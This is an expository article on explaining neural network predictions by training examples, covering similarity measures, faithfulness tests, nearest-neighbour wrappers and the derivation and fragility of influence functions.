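# The limits of explaining a neural network by its training examples

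## What it means to explain a prediction by examples

An example-based explanation explains a model's output by showing the user examples from the model's training data. For example, a program might label a photograph "cat" and show five photographs of cats from its training data next to the label. The method suits many kinds of model, but much of the interest in it concerns neural networks, because nobody can read the reason for an output directly from a network's millions of internal numbers.

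### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label. It computes these probabilities through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. An input's representation at an internal layer is the list of numbers that layer produces for it. A black cat on snow and a white cat on a dark rug have very different pixel values, but in a good classifier their representations near the output may be almost the same.

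A training example, in this setting, is a picture together with its correct label. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output falls from that label: small if the network gives "cat" a high probability for a picture of a cat, large if it does not. With training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and weights $\theta$, training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(z_i, \theta)$$

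The gradient of the loss measures how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes as each weight changes. Training computes it on a batch of examples, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of 60 million weights that learned 1,000 labels from 1.3 million pictures. Today's largest networks have thousands of times as many weights.

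After training, the network labels a new picture using only its weights, not the training pictures. Each training picture has left some trace in the weights, but that trace is mixed with the traces of all the others. Most of the dispute over explaining networks by examples stems from this mixing.

### "A cat because these were cats"

Krizhevsky and colleagues published a figure of this kind. It shows five test pictures in a column, each beside its nearest neighbours, the training pictures whose representations in the last hidden layer are closest to its own. Which pictures count as nearest depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

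In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) credits the idea of explaining predictions by examples to a 1999 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*. As the title indicates, the difficulty is that the explanation works by cases but the model does not. Lipton sorts ways of interpreting a model into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc explanation draws further useful information out of a finished model, often without showing how it works. Lipton puts explanation by example in the second group, with verbal justifications and visualisations. For example, a prediction that a tumour is malignant might be explained by pointing to other tumours that the model treats as similar. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies in support of a treatment. Post-hoc explanation is attractive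 because a developer can keep the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards.

People reason from past cases all the time, and researchers have built both software and theory on the habit. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give the example of someone who picks up a new video game and draws on old ones. They recount the standard description of case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution to fit, and retain the result for next time. Economists have a formal counterpart in the case-based decision theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler. As Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, set it out, the value of an action $a$ in a situation $x$ is

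$$U(x,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i(x)\, r_i(a)$$

where $r_i(a)$ is the return that action $a$ has in past case $i$, and $\omega_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the relevance of that case to the present one. Here the cases really do the deciding. Delete one that has some relevance and a nonzero return, and the sum changes. An example-based explanation of a neural network borrows the look of this procedure without any guarantee that the network follows it.

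There is still a good practical argument for borrowing it. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, compared cases with the main alternative of the time, approximating the opaque model with readable rules or a decision tree. Such approximations either lose accuracy or become too convoluted to read. A past case stays equally simple however complicated the model is, and the user has little reason to doubt it because it really happened. Nugent and Cunningham also noted that a novice may not see why the retrieved case is relevant, because much of the expertise is in the similarity measure.

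### Resemblance and influence

The five cat photographs shown next to the label could be the training pictures most similar to the new one, or the ones that did most to make the network output "cat". Poché and colleagues call the first kind similar examples and the second influential instances. Similarity is a comparison between two inputs, while influence is a causal claim that the output would have been different if the picture had been missing from training or counted for less. Retraining the network without the picture would test that claim directly, and influence functions are formulas that estimate the result without retraining.

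Methods that score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour are usually called training data attribution. The scores can be negative. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes how this happens when the model treats a training example as similar to the input, but the example has a different label and so counts against the prediction. For example, a picture labelled "lynx" could be among the most influential pictures for a prediction of "cat" even though it makes that prediction less likely.

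A method's name does not always show which question it addresses. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), "training data attribution" means retrieving the passages of training text whose representations are most similar to an output. The paper acknowledges this and explains that the calculation behind influence functions is intractable at its scale.

Other systems do the same to save computation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a public tool for a family of language models (networks that produce text). It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of a model's training data for verbatim matches with the model's answer, in about four and a half seconds. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open training documents that contain the same words. Liu and colleagues assume that such documents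 are likely to have influenced the answer, but they warn users not to read a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

The training examples that most resemble a prediction can differ from those that most influence it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in a language model with 8 billion weights, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. For each of 5,415 simple facts, they retrieved ten sentences out of 19.6 million from Wikipedia, once with an ordinary keyword search and once with their own method, which estimates influence from gradients. Keyword search found at least one sentence stating the fact for 77% of the facts, compared with 50% for the gradient method. They then trained the finished model for one extra step on each retrieved sentence and recorded how much the probability of the right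 answer rose. Sentences from the gradient method raised it by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for sentences from keyword search and 0.52% for sentences already known to state the fact.

Some of the influential passages are odd. When the model correctly predicted that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may be guessing from the link between names and nationalities, in which case the passage would help explain the guess despite being a poor source for the fact. One extra training step only approximates the effect of retraining without the sentence, which would be too expensive at this scale. The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, but it did not close. Even for the largest model in the study, a user who was shown the most similar text to explain where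 an answer came from would often have been looking at the wrong passages.

### Mechanism, robustness, generalisation

Someone who fully understood the cat classifier could say which training pictures resemble the new photograph and which ones changed the output. They could also answer three other questions.

The question of mechanism is what steps the network takes to get from these pixels to "cat". The five photographs are compatible with a network that detects pointed ears, one that detects fur, or one that detects the sofas on which people tend to photograph their cats. Poché and colleagues give the example of an object that is both red and round. The viewer sees red, round neighbours and concludes that colour matters, when the model's output depends on the shape.

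Robustness is the degree to which an output stays the same under small changes to the input. A robust image classifier, for example, would still label a picture "cat" if the picture changed slightly. A network that does well on ordinary tests may not be robust. Lipton cites the 2013 discovery, by Szegedy and colleagues, that image classifiers mislabel pictures after alterations too small for a person to notice. These networks had not simply memorised their training data, since they did well on new pictures from the same source.

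Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs it was not trained on. The hard part is predicting its behaviour on kinds of input absent from training, such as a pencil sketch of a cat when training contained only photographs. The usual test sets aside a random part of the data, so it covers only kinds of input that were in training. Lipton retells a case in which a model learned to predict the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost the care that kept them alive. Explaining the prediction by examples would not have prevented this. The nearest past cases would have been real asthma patients who survived, and a doctor shown their files would have had more reason to trust the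 prediction.

### When an explanation is true of the model

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, as the asthma files would have, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Faithfulness is also much harder to check than plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions.

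Explanations can also fall short in soundness or completeness, terms that Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed from formal logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). It is less sound if it describes a complicated model by means of a simpler one, and less complete if it describes only some of the model's reasoning.

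Example-based explanations are bound to be incomplete, because a reader can take in only a handful of examples and the training set may hold billions. The choice of examples matters more than one might expect. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) note in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* that the highest-ranked examples are often outliers that score highly for almost any output, or near-repeats of one another. By their measure, common selection methods often did worse than random selection.

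The soundness of explaining predictions by examples is more contested. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that this practice, also called case-based explanation, is sound only for nearest-neighbour classifiers and similar models, which label a new input by looking up stored ones, because for any other model it implies a procedure that the model does not follow. The mismatch is sometimes visible, as in an earlier system by Dodge and colleagues that explained predictions of reoffending. The system counted people in the training data who had the same recorded features as the person being assessed, but in 16% of test cases, fewer than half of those people had the label it was supposed to justify.

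Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, replied that this objection is too broad. If similar problems in a field tend to have similar solutions, and the past cases are reliable, showing those cases gives some assurance about the answer, but none about how the model reached it. To learn that, the reader needs a similarity measure based on the factors the model uses. Leake added that car accidents are partly due to chance, so one similar driver who crashed is weak support for any insurance decision.

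Much of this disagreement is about the word "because". The statement "The network gives these training pictures nearly the same representation as yours" is sound if someone has measured it. "It's a cat because these were cats" adds a causal claim, and whether that claim is true depends on facts about the network that can't be learned from the photographs.

The thesis to test is that, in general, training examples can show what an input resembles and, given the right calculation, which data an output came from, but that mechanism, robustness and generalisation need other kinds of evidence, even when the list of examples is perfect. The thesis would be false if a reader with only such a list could work out the network's steps, or predict its output for an altered photograph or a pencil sketch. The most serious reason to doubt the thesis is the mathematical result that, under certain conditions,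 a network's prediction exactly equals a sum over its training examples.

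## How similar training examples are chosen

The simplest example-based explanation is a list of nearest neighbours. To produce one, a developer picks a feature map, which turns every input into a list of numbers, and a measure of how close two such lists are. A program then scores every training example by its closeness to the new input and shows the user the few that score highest. The examples shown depend on the feature map and the measure, and the network does not determine either one.

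### Feature maps and measures

The crudest feature map leaves the input as it is, so two photographs are close if their pixels match. The resulting list of similar examples depends only on the data, so any other network trained on the same pictures would get the same explanation. To make the explanation depend on the network, the developer can compare the network's representations of the inputs. Caruana and colleagues proposed using the last hidden layer for this in 1999, according to Poché and colleagues. Later researchers have also compared maps of how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The developer can also join the representations from all the hidden layers into one long vector.

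The gradient of the loss can also serve as a feature map. It maps an example $z$ to the list $g(z) = \nabla_\theta\, l(z, \theta)$, which has one number per weight and determines how a training step on $z$ would shift each weight. Two examples are close in this sense if training on either would shift the weights in similar directions. A new photograph has no correct label for computing the loss, so the program uses the network's predicted label.

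Three measures are common. For two feature lists $a$ and $b$, they are

$$\text{distance} = \lVert a - b \rVert, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}, \qquad \text{dot product} = \langle a, b\rangle = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$. Distance is the straight-line gap between two points. Cosine compares only their directions from the origin and equals 1 when the directions match. The dot product rewards matching directions too, but it also grows with length.

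Suppose the feature map gives two numbers per input, the new input is $(1, 0)$, and there are three training examples:

| Training example | Distance | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0.5) | **0.50** | 0.894 | 1 |
| B = (2, 0.1) | 1.00 | **0.999** | 2 |
| C = (5, 5) | 6.40 | 0.707 | **5** |

A ranks first by distance, B by cosine and C by dot product. A user who sees only the top example would see a different one under each measure, even though the network, the data and the feature map are the same. C ranks first by dot product only because its feature vector is long. It is the furthest of the three from the new input and points 45 degrees away from it.

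A ranking also always puts some training example first, even if nothing in the training data is much like the new input. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, asks how similar is similar enough, since similarity scores often have no natural scale. The manager of a journal rated B might see a similar journal that also got a B, and still wonder whether their own journal is different enough to deserve an A.

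### Three tests

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, ran three tests on fourteen combinations of feature map and measure. They used six image, text and tabular datasets, with logistic regression models and neural networks of up to 2.2 million weights.

The model randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues devised for another kind of explanation, ranks the training data twice for the same input, once with the trained network and once with a copy whose weights are random. The random copy can't classify anything, so if the two rankings match, the explanation doesn't depend on what the network learned. Hanawa and colleagues wanted the correlation between the rankings to be close to zero.

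The identical class test checks whether the top training example has the label that the network predicted. A dog given as the top example for a predicted cat would fail. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original labels into two broad ones and trained new models on those. They then checked whether the top example for a cat was still a cat, rather than, say, a frog with the same broad label.

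The table gives eight of the fourteen results. The last two columns show the share of test inputs that passed, averaged over datasets and models.

| Feature map and measure | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input, distance | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last layer, distance | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last layer, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
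| Last layer, dot product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| All layers, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Gradient, dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient, cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Seven of the fourteen combinations failed the randomisation test. Those that compare raw inputs were bound to fail, because they don't use the network to rank examples. They also do badly on visually complicated pictures. The nearest picture by pixels had the predicted label for 93% of handwritten digits but only 26% of small photographs. The failure of the measures that use all layers is more surprising. On handwritten digits, their rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation of almost 0.8, probably because the early layers of a random network still preserve much of the original picture.

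The dot products did badly for the reason that C came first in the worked example. Write $\phi$ for the feature map. An unwanted training example $u$ outranks a good one $v$ for the input $q$ whenever

$$\lVert \phi(v)\rVert < \lVert \phi(u)\rVert \cos(\phi(q), \phi(u))$$

For C the right-hand side is 5, so C outranks every training example whose gradient is shorter than 5, even one whose gradient points in exactly the same direction as the input's. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few photographs with very long gradients ranked first for many test pictures, regardless of what the pictures showed. Influence functions have the same weakness because they are also dot products of gradients, adjusted for the curvature of the loss.

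Dividing by the lengths helps some measures much more than others. For a small network trained on photographs, it raised the identical class score of the Fisher kernel, another adjusted gradient measure, from 0.20 to 0.93, but raised the influence function's score only from 0.10 to 0.12.

The low scores show that the examples ranked highest by influence functions are a poor choice for explanations like "this is a cat because these were cats." Influence functions could still be good at measuring influence, since an influential picture can have a different label.

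### What a pass is worth

The 0.996 for gradient cosine looks like a triumph, but much of it comes from the label. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that the measure splits into two factors:

$$\cos(g(z), g(z')) = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are their residuals. A residual is the model's predicted probabilities minus the right answer, which is written as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The entry for the correct label is therefore never positive, and the other entries are never negative. If two examples share a label, their residuals have matching signs, so the first factor can't be negative. With only two possible labels, the first factor is exactly 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. Gradient cosine tends to return an example with the predicted label because the label is part of the calculation.

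Hanawa and colleagues found the same pattern in a deep network. They also found that the residual factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient contributes something.

A worthless method could pass two of the three tests, failing only the subclass test. For example, a program could list all the training pictures with the predicted label in random order, followed by all the others in random order. It would pass the identical class test every time. With ten labels, its rankings for a trained and a random network would be almost uncorrelated, so it would also pass the randomisation test.

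Hanawa and colleagues call their three tests minimal requirements. Failing any of them makes a measure unsuitable, but one that passes them all may still misrepresent the network. The threshold for passing is also lenient, since the last-layer distance passed the randomisation test overall despite a correlation of 0.62 on one dataset.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests of faithfulness by which comparisons they make, how they score each one, and how they combine the scores. The randomisation test makes only one comparison relevant to faithfulness, between a trained network and a random one, and this is an easy case. A harder comparison would take two trained networks that give the same labels, one by detecting ears and the other by detecting sofas. A measure could pass the randomisation test and still return the same neighbours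 for both networks.

### The same choice in language models

Researchers still use gradient cosine to pick explanatory examples for language models. *Select or Project* (2026) describes the full version, in which each example's list has as many entries as the model has weights, and evaluates shorter substitutes. For a model with billions of weights, storing and comparing the full lists takes a great deal of storage space and computation.

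A feature map that takes less compute would produce a different list of similar examples. For 500 pairs of sentences and a language model with 7 billion weights, *GradientSpace* (2025) computed each pair's cosine twice, once from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and once from gradients. The embedding score was a poor guide to the gradient score. Training on two sentences with nearly the same meaning can change the model's weights in different directions.

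*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with twelve methods and seven language models of up to 8 billion weights. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and overlapping words. The correlation between gradient rankings and embedding rankings was negligible.

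They also set an easier task, which was to use one method's scores for two training documents to predict which document another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were from the same family. Between families, only the pairings of word overlap with embeddings exceeded 65%.

The lists give some idea of why. A standard keyword search often matched documents on boilerplate instructions that recur throughout the training data. Searches using gradients, internal states or embeddings more often grouped documents by the behaviour they teach. They sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. These topics are unrelated, and a user shown one as an explanation of the other would be baffled. But the match may reflect something real about the model, since it has learned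 to give a stock reply in both cases.

### Dodge's objection

Dodge objects that neighbours are a sound explanation only for a nearest-neighbour classifier or something similar. Dodge said in a talk that explaining any other model as if it worked this way means "you are lying to people". Better measures of similarity do not resolve this objection.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on 4,222 people to predict reoffending from race, age band, severity of the charge, number of earlier convictions and whether the person had a juvenile record. With so few features, many people had identical entries. In 16% of cases, most of the people with the same entries had the opposite label to the one predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. For example, it would justify predicting that someone will reoffend by citing a group in which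 most people did not. In 24% of cases, between 45% and 55% of the group had the predicted label, which is too even a split to justify the prediction.

A better similarity measure could not have prevented this, because the neighbours matched the person on every feature and their distance was already zero. The contradiction arose because logistic regression learns one set of weights from everybody, not only from people identical to this one. It adds up the contributions of the features, and the total can contradict the outcomes in a particular group.

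This was a simple model, and neural networks may do better or worse. The identical class test gives a rough idea of how they do, because it counts how often the top neighbour's label contradicts the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues found such contradictions in about 11% of cases on average when they measured similarity by the cosine of last-layer representations. The rate ranged from almost zero for their largest image network to 26% for a small network that classified vehicles from a table of measurements.

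Dodge also argues that the distance to a neighbour doesn't show how secure a prediction is. A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. A small change to an input can change its label if the input is close to a boundary, but not if it is far away. Two users could therefore each see a neighbour at the same distance, even though one user's prediction is secure and the other's was nearly different. They couldn't tell this from the list of neighbours unless the neighbours' labels were mixed.

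Distances also depend on which features the data includes. Two drivers with matching records may differ in how much they drink, and recording that could change which drivers count as neighbours. This seems to be mainly a weakness of the prediction, since the model has no access to the missing feature either, though Dodge treats it as a special weakness of explaining by cases. A neighbour list could describe such a model accurately and still be poor grounds for setting somebody's insurance premium.

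Hüllermeier argues that a nearest-neighbour rule can be a reasonable stand-in for another model, because most learning methods are more likely to give two similar inputs the same label than different ones. The stand-in works best well inside a region where the model gives a single label and worst near the boundary between labels, where a user has most reason to ask for an explanation.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids the objection by requiring only that the similarity scores reflect the model's actual representation. That holds automatically if the program retrieves examples with the same layers that feed the prediction.

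### Letting the neighbours decide

The most direct reply to Dodge is to change the model so that the neighbours do produce the answer. Su, Li and Lease (*Wrapper Boxes*, 2023) take an ordinary trained network and remove its final step, which turns the last internal representation into a label. They store the representations of all the training examples. The network then computes a representation of each new text, and the five nearest training examples vote on its label, so a user who sees those five examples and their labels can see every vote.

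Su and colleagues found that replacing a network's prediction with a vote among the neighbours changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every test, and sometimes raised it. They tested three language models on recognising toxic statements and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The original networks were right about 81% to 83% of the time on the first task and 90% to 92% on the second.

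In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) do much the same for images. Their method, EBE-DNN, compares images by their representations at a chosen layer of the network. It finds the training images closest to the input by cosine similarity, usually ten, and predicts the label by a vote among them. They tried each of the network's 20 convolutional layers on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. With a well-chosen layer, the vote was about as accurate as the network on photographs and often more accurate on digits and clothing.

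In both systems, the examples determine the output, and anyone can check this. Su and colleagues deleted the nearest examples with the winning label one by one until the decision changed, which it eventually did for every test input. The toxicity task took a median of 211 deletions. Removing only the five displayed examples would usually have left the decision unchanged, because other nearby examples had the same label.

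An explanation also needs to include every neighbour that voted on the label. One statement about government services was labelled "benign" although its nearest neighbour was labelled "harmful", so seeing only that neighbour would have misled a user. In another version, the new text takes the label of the closest of two or three clusters of training examples. This version lost at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy, but the examples behind each decision are an entire cluster. Even the smaller cluster of toxicity examples from one model contained 1,800 statements, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

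Su and colleagues' explanations meet Dodge's condition, but for a new model. They say the explanations are faithful to the wrapper and not to the original network, and the two can disagree even when their accuracy is nearly the same. With one of the language models, the neighbours' vote was slightly more accurate than the network on the toxicity task. It caught 68% of the toxic statements, compared with the network's 74%, but raised fewer false alarms. These figures imply that the two gave different labels to at least 41 of the 940 test statements. For those statements, the neighbours are evidence for an answer that the network did not give. A developer can avoid this mismatch by deploying the wrapper in place of the network, which would often be reasonable given the accuracy figures.

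The representation would still need explaining, because it defines what counts as near. Dong and colleagues show that the examples returned depend heavily on which layer's representation is used. For a photograph of a blue car, the early layers returned pictures with similar colours, often blue and white. The middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights, and the deepest returned vehicles in general, some of which looked nothing like the original. On photographs, the vote at layers 16 and 19 was about as accurate as the network, but the vote at layer 15 was much less accurate. Each of these lists faithfully explains a different classifier, but none explains how the network turned pixels into a representation in which those pictures are close together, which takes nearly all of the computation.

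With larger language models, Su and colleagues found that voting directly on the representations could be much less accurate, so they first fitted a logistic regression and compared its output scores. When the only labels are "toxic" and "benign", each statement gets a single score. Its neighbours are then the statements that the regression rates as about equally toxic, whatever they are about, and the score itself is explained by the regression and the layers beneath it.

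The deletion experiment has a similar limit. When Su and colleagues removed a training example from the vote, they kept the representation fixed, even though the network had learned it partly from that example. Training without the example might have moved every other point in the space and changed which ones were near. The vote therefore shows only what each example contributes after training.

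## How methods estimate which examples changed a prediction

To measure what a picture contributed during training, a developer can train the network again without it and compare the two networks' outputs. The difference is the picture's leave-one-out effect. Write $\hat\theta$ for the weights learned from all $n$ training examples, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the weights learned from all of them except $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the loss for a test example is

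$$l(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - l(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$$

If this number is positive, the network does worse on the test example without $z$, so $z$ helped. Computing it for each of the 1.3 million pictures used to train Krizhevsky and colleagues' network would take 1.3 million more training runs, so most methods estimate it instead.

### The influence function

Statisticians worked out a shortcut for simple models in the 1970s, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to neural networks. Instead of removing $z$, they give it a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ and work out how the best weights respond:

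$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \epsilon\, l(z,\theta)$$

Each example already has a share of $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ completely.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\nabla l(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$. If $\epsilon$ is small, the weights move only a short distance $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. Over that distance the gradient of the average loss changes by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that records how the loss curves in every direction. The gradient started at zero, so the condition becomes $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla l(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, which gives

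$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla l(z,\hat\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ and multiplying by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated effect of removing $z$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla l(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla l(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last factor, the training example's gradient, measures how strongly $z$ affects the weights. It is small for examples the network already fits well and large for outliers and mislabelled pictures. The first factor measures how much the test loss depends on the weights that change.

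The factor in the middle, $H^{-1}$, accounts for how changing the weights would affect the loss on all the other examples. If moving the weights in some direction would raise the loss on many of them, the curvature in that direction is high and removing $z$ has little effect there. Koh and Liang tested how much this factor matters on a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test 7, though many were in fact harmful.

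### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which it fits to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 using the loss $l(z,\theta) = \tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, $\theta = 4$. There, the gradient for the number 10 is $\theta - z = -6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives $\Delta \approx 6\epsilon$. Removing 10 corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/4$, for an estimated change of −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

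| Number removed | New mean | True change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

With four numbers, every estimate is three quarters of the true change, because the formula keeps the curvature fixed at 1 when removing a number lowers it to 3/4. For the mean of $n$ numbers, every estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so the ranking is still correct, and with a thousand numbers each estimate would be off by 0.1%.

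Koh and Liang checked the formula by retraining. For a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. For a network with 2,616 weights, the correlation over the 100 most influential examples was 0.86.

Koh and Liang also used influence scores to trace a model's errors to its training data. They took the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, and removed 20 children who had not been readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and a logistic regression trained on these records made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one of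 the wrong predictions, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### Where the derivation fails in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the minimum is the only one, and that $H$ has an inverse. All three assumptions usually fail for deep networks. Developers often stop training early, so the gradient isn't zero, and a network with more weights than training examples can have many equally good minima.

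The Hessian $H$ of a network with 60 million weights would have 3.6 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing it in full by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient directly. This doesn't solve the problem that the loss may be flat in some directions, which leaves $H$ with no inverse, or curve downwards in others. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This makes $H$ invertible but also changes the quantity the formula estimates.

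Training is also partly random. Two networks trained on the same data can give different outputs if they start from different weights or see the data in a different order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of any estimate $\hat f$ of an output $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

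A better method can shrink the first part. The second is the variation between training runs, and no choice of $\hat f$ affects it.

This variation can hide the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 sequences, one at a time, from a small language model's training set of 1,024 sequences. Averaging over 50 random seeds, this took 2,550 training runs.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) measured how closely the estimates match retraining as networks grow. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates and retraining rank the training examples in the same order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For a tiny network that classifies flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a similar network from 8 units to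 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, it fell from 0.87 for a network of 2,600 weights to 0.22 for one with 50 layers.

The results also varied between test pictures. With one small network, the correlation was 0.92 for some pictures and 0.38 for others, and a user could not tell from a list of influential examples which kind of picture they had. For some networks trained on small photographs, the estimates were better without weight decay.

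On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training pictures, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted the retraining here as much as the formula, because when they trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test picture fell by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of deleting a single picture. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) later examined how researchers validate the estimates.

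### A different quantity

Bae, Ng and colleagues argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the formula correlates poorly with retraining because it is a good estimate of something else. They split the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts and measured each one.

Two of the parts are approximation errors. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line, and the software only approximates the product with $H^{-1}$. In most of the networks tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other parts, which come from differences between retraining and what the formula describes. Retraining starts from fresh weights, while the formula describes small movements around the finished ones. Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones. If the network had not finished learning, retraining from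 its current weights mostly shows the effect of training for longer.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the formula does track, the proximal Bregman response function. If $\theta_s$ are the weights at the end of training and $f(\theta, x)$ is the network's output, it gives the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta_s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\, l(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

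$D_i$ measures how far the network's output for training example $i$ has moved from its original output. The calculation starts from the trained network and makes it perform worse on $z$, while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to their original values.

One experiment deleted random training examples for networks trained on handwritten digits and compared the influence estimates with three definitions of the true effect. The table gives the rank correlations.

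| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

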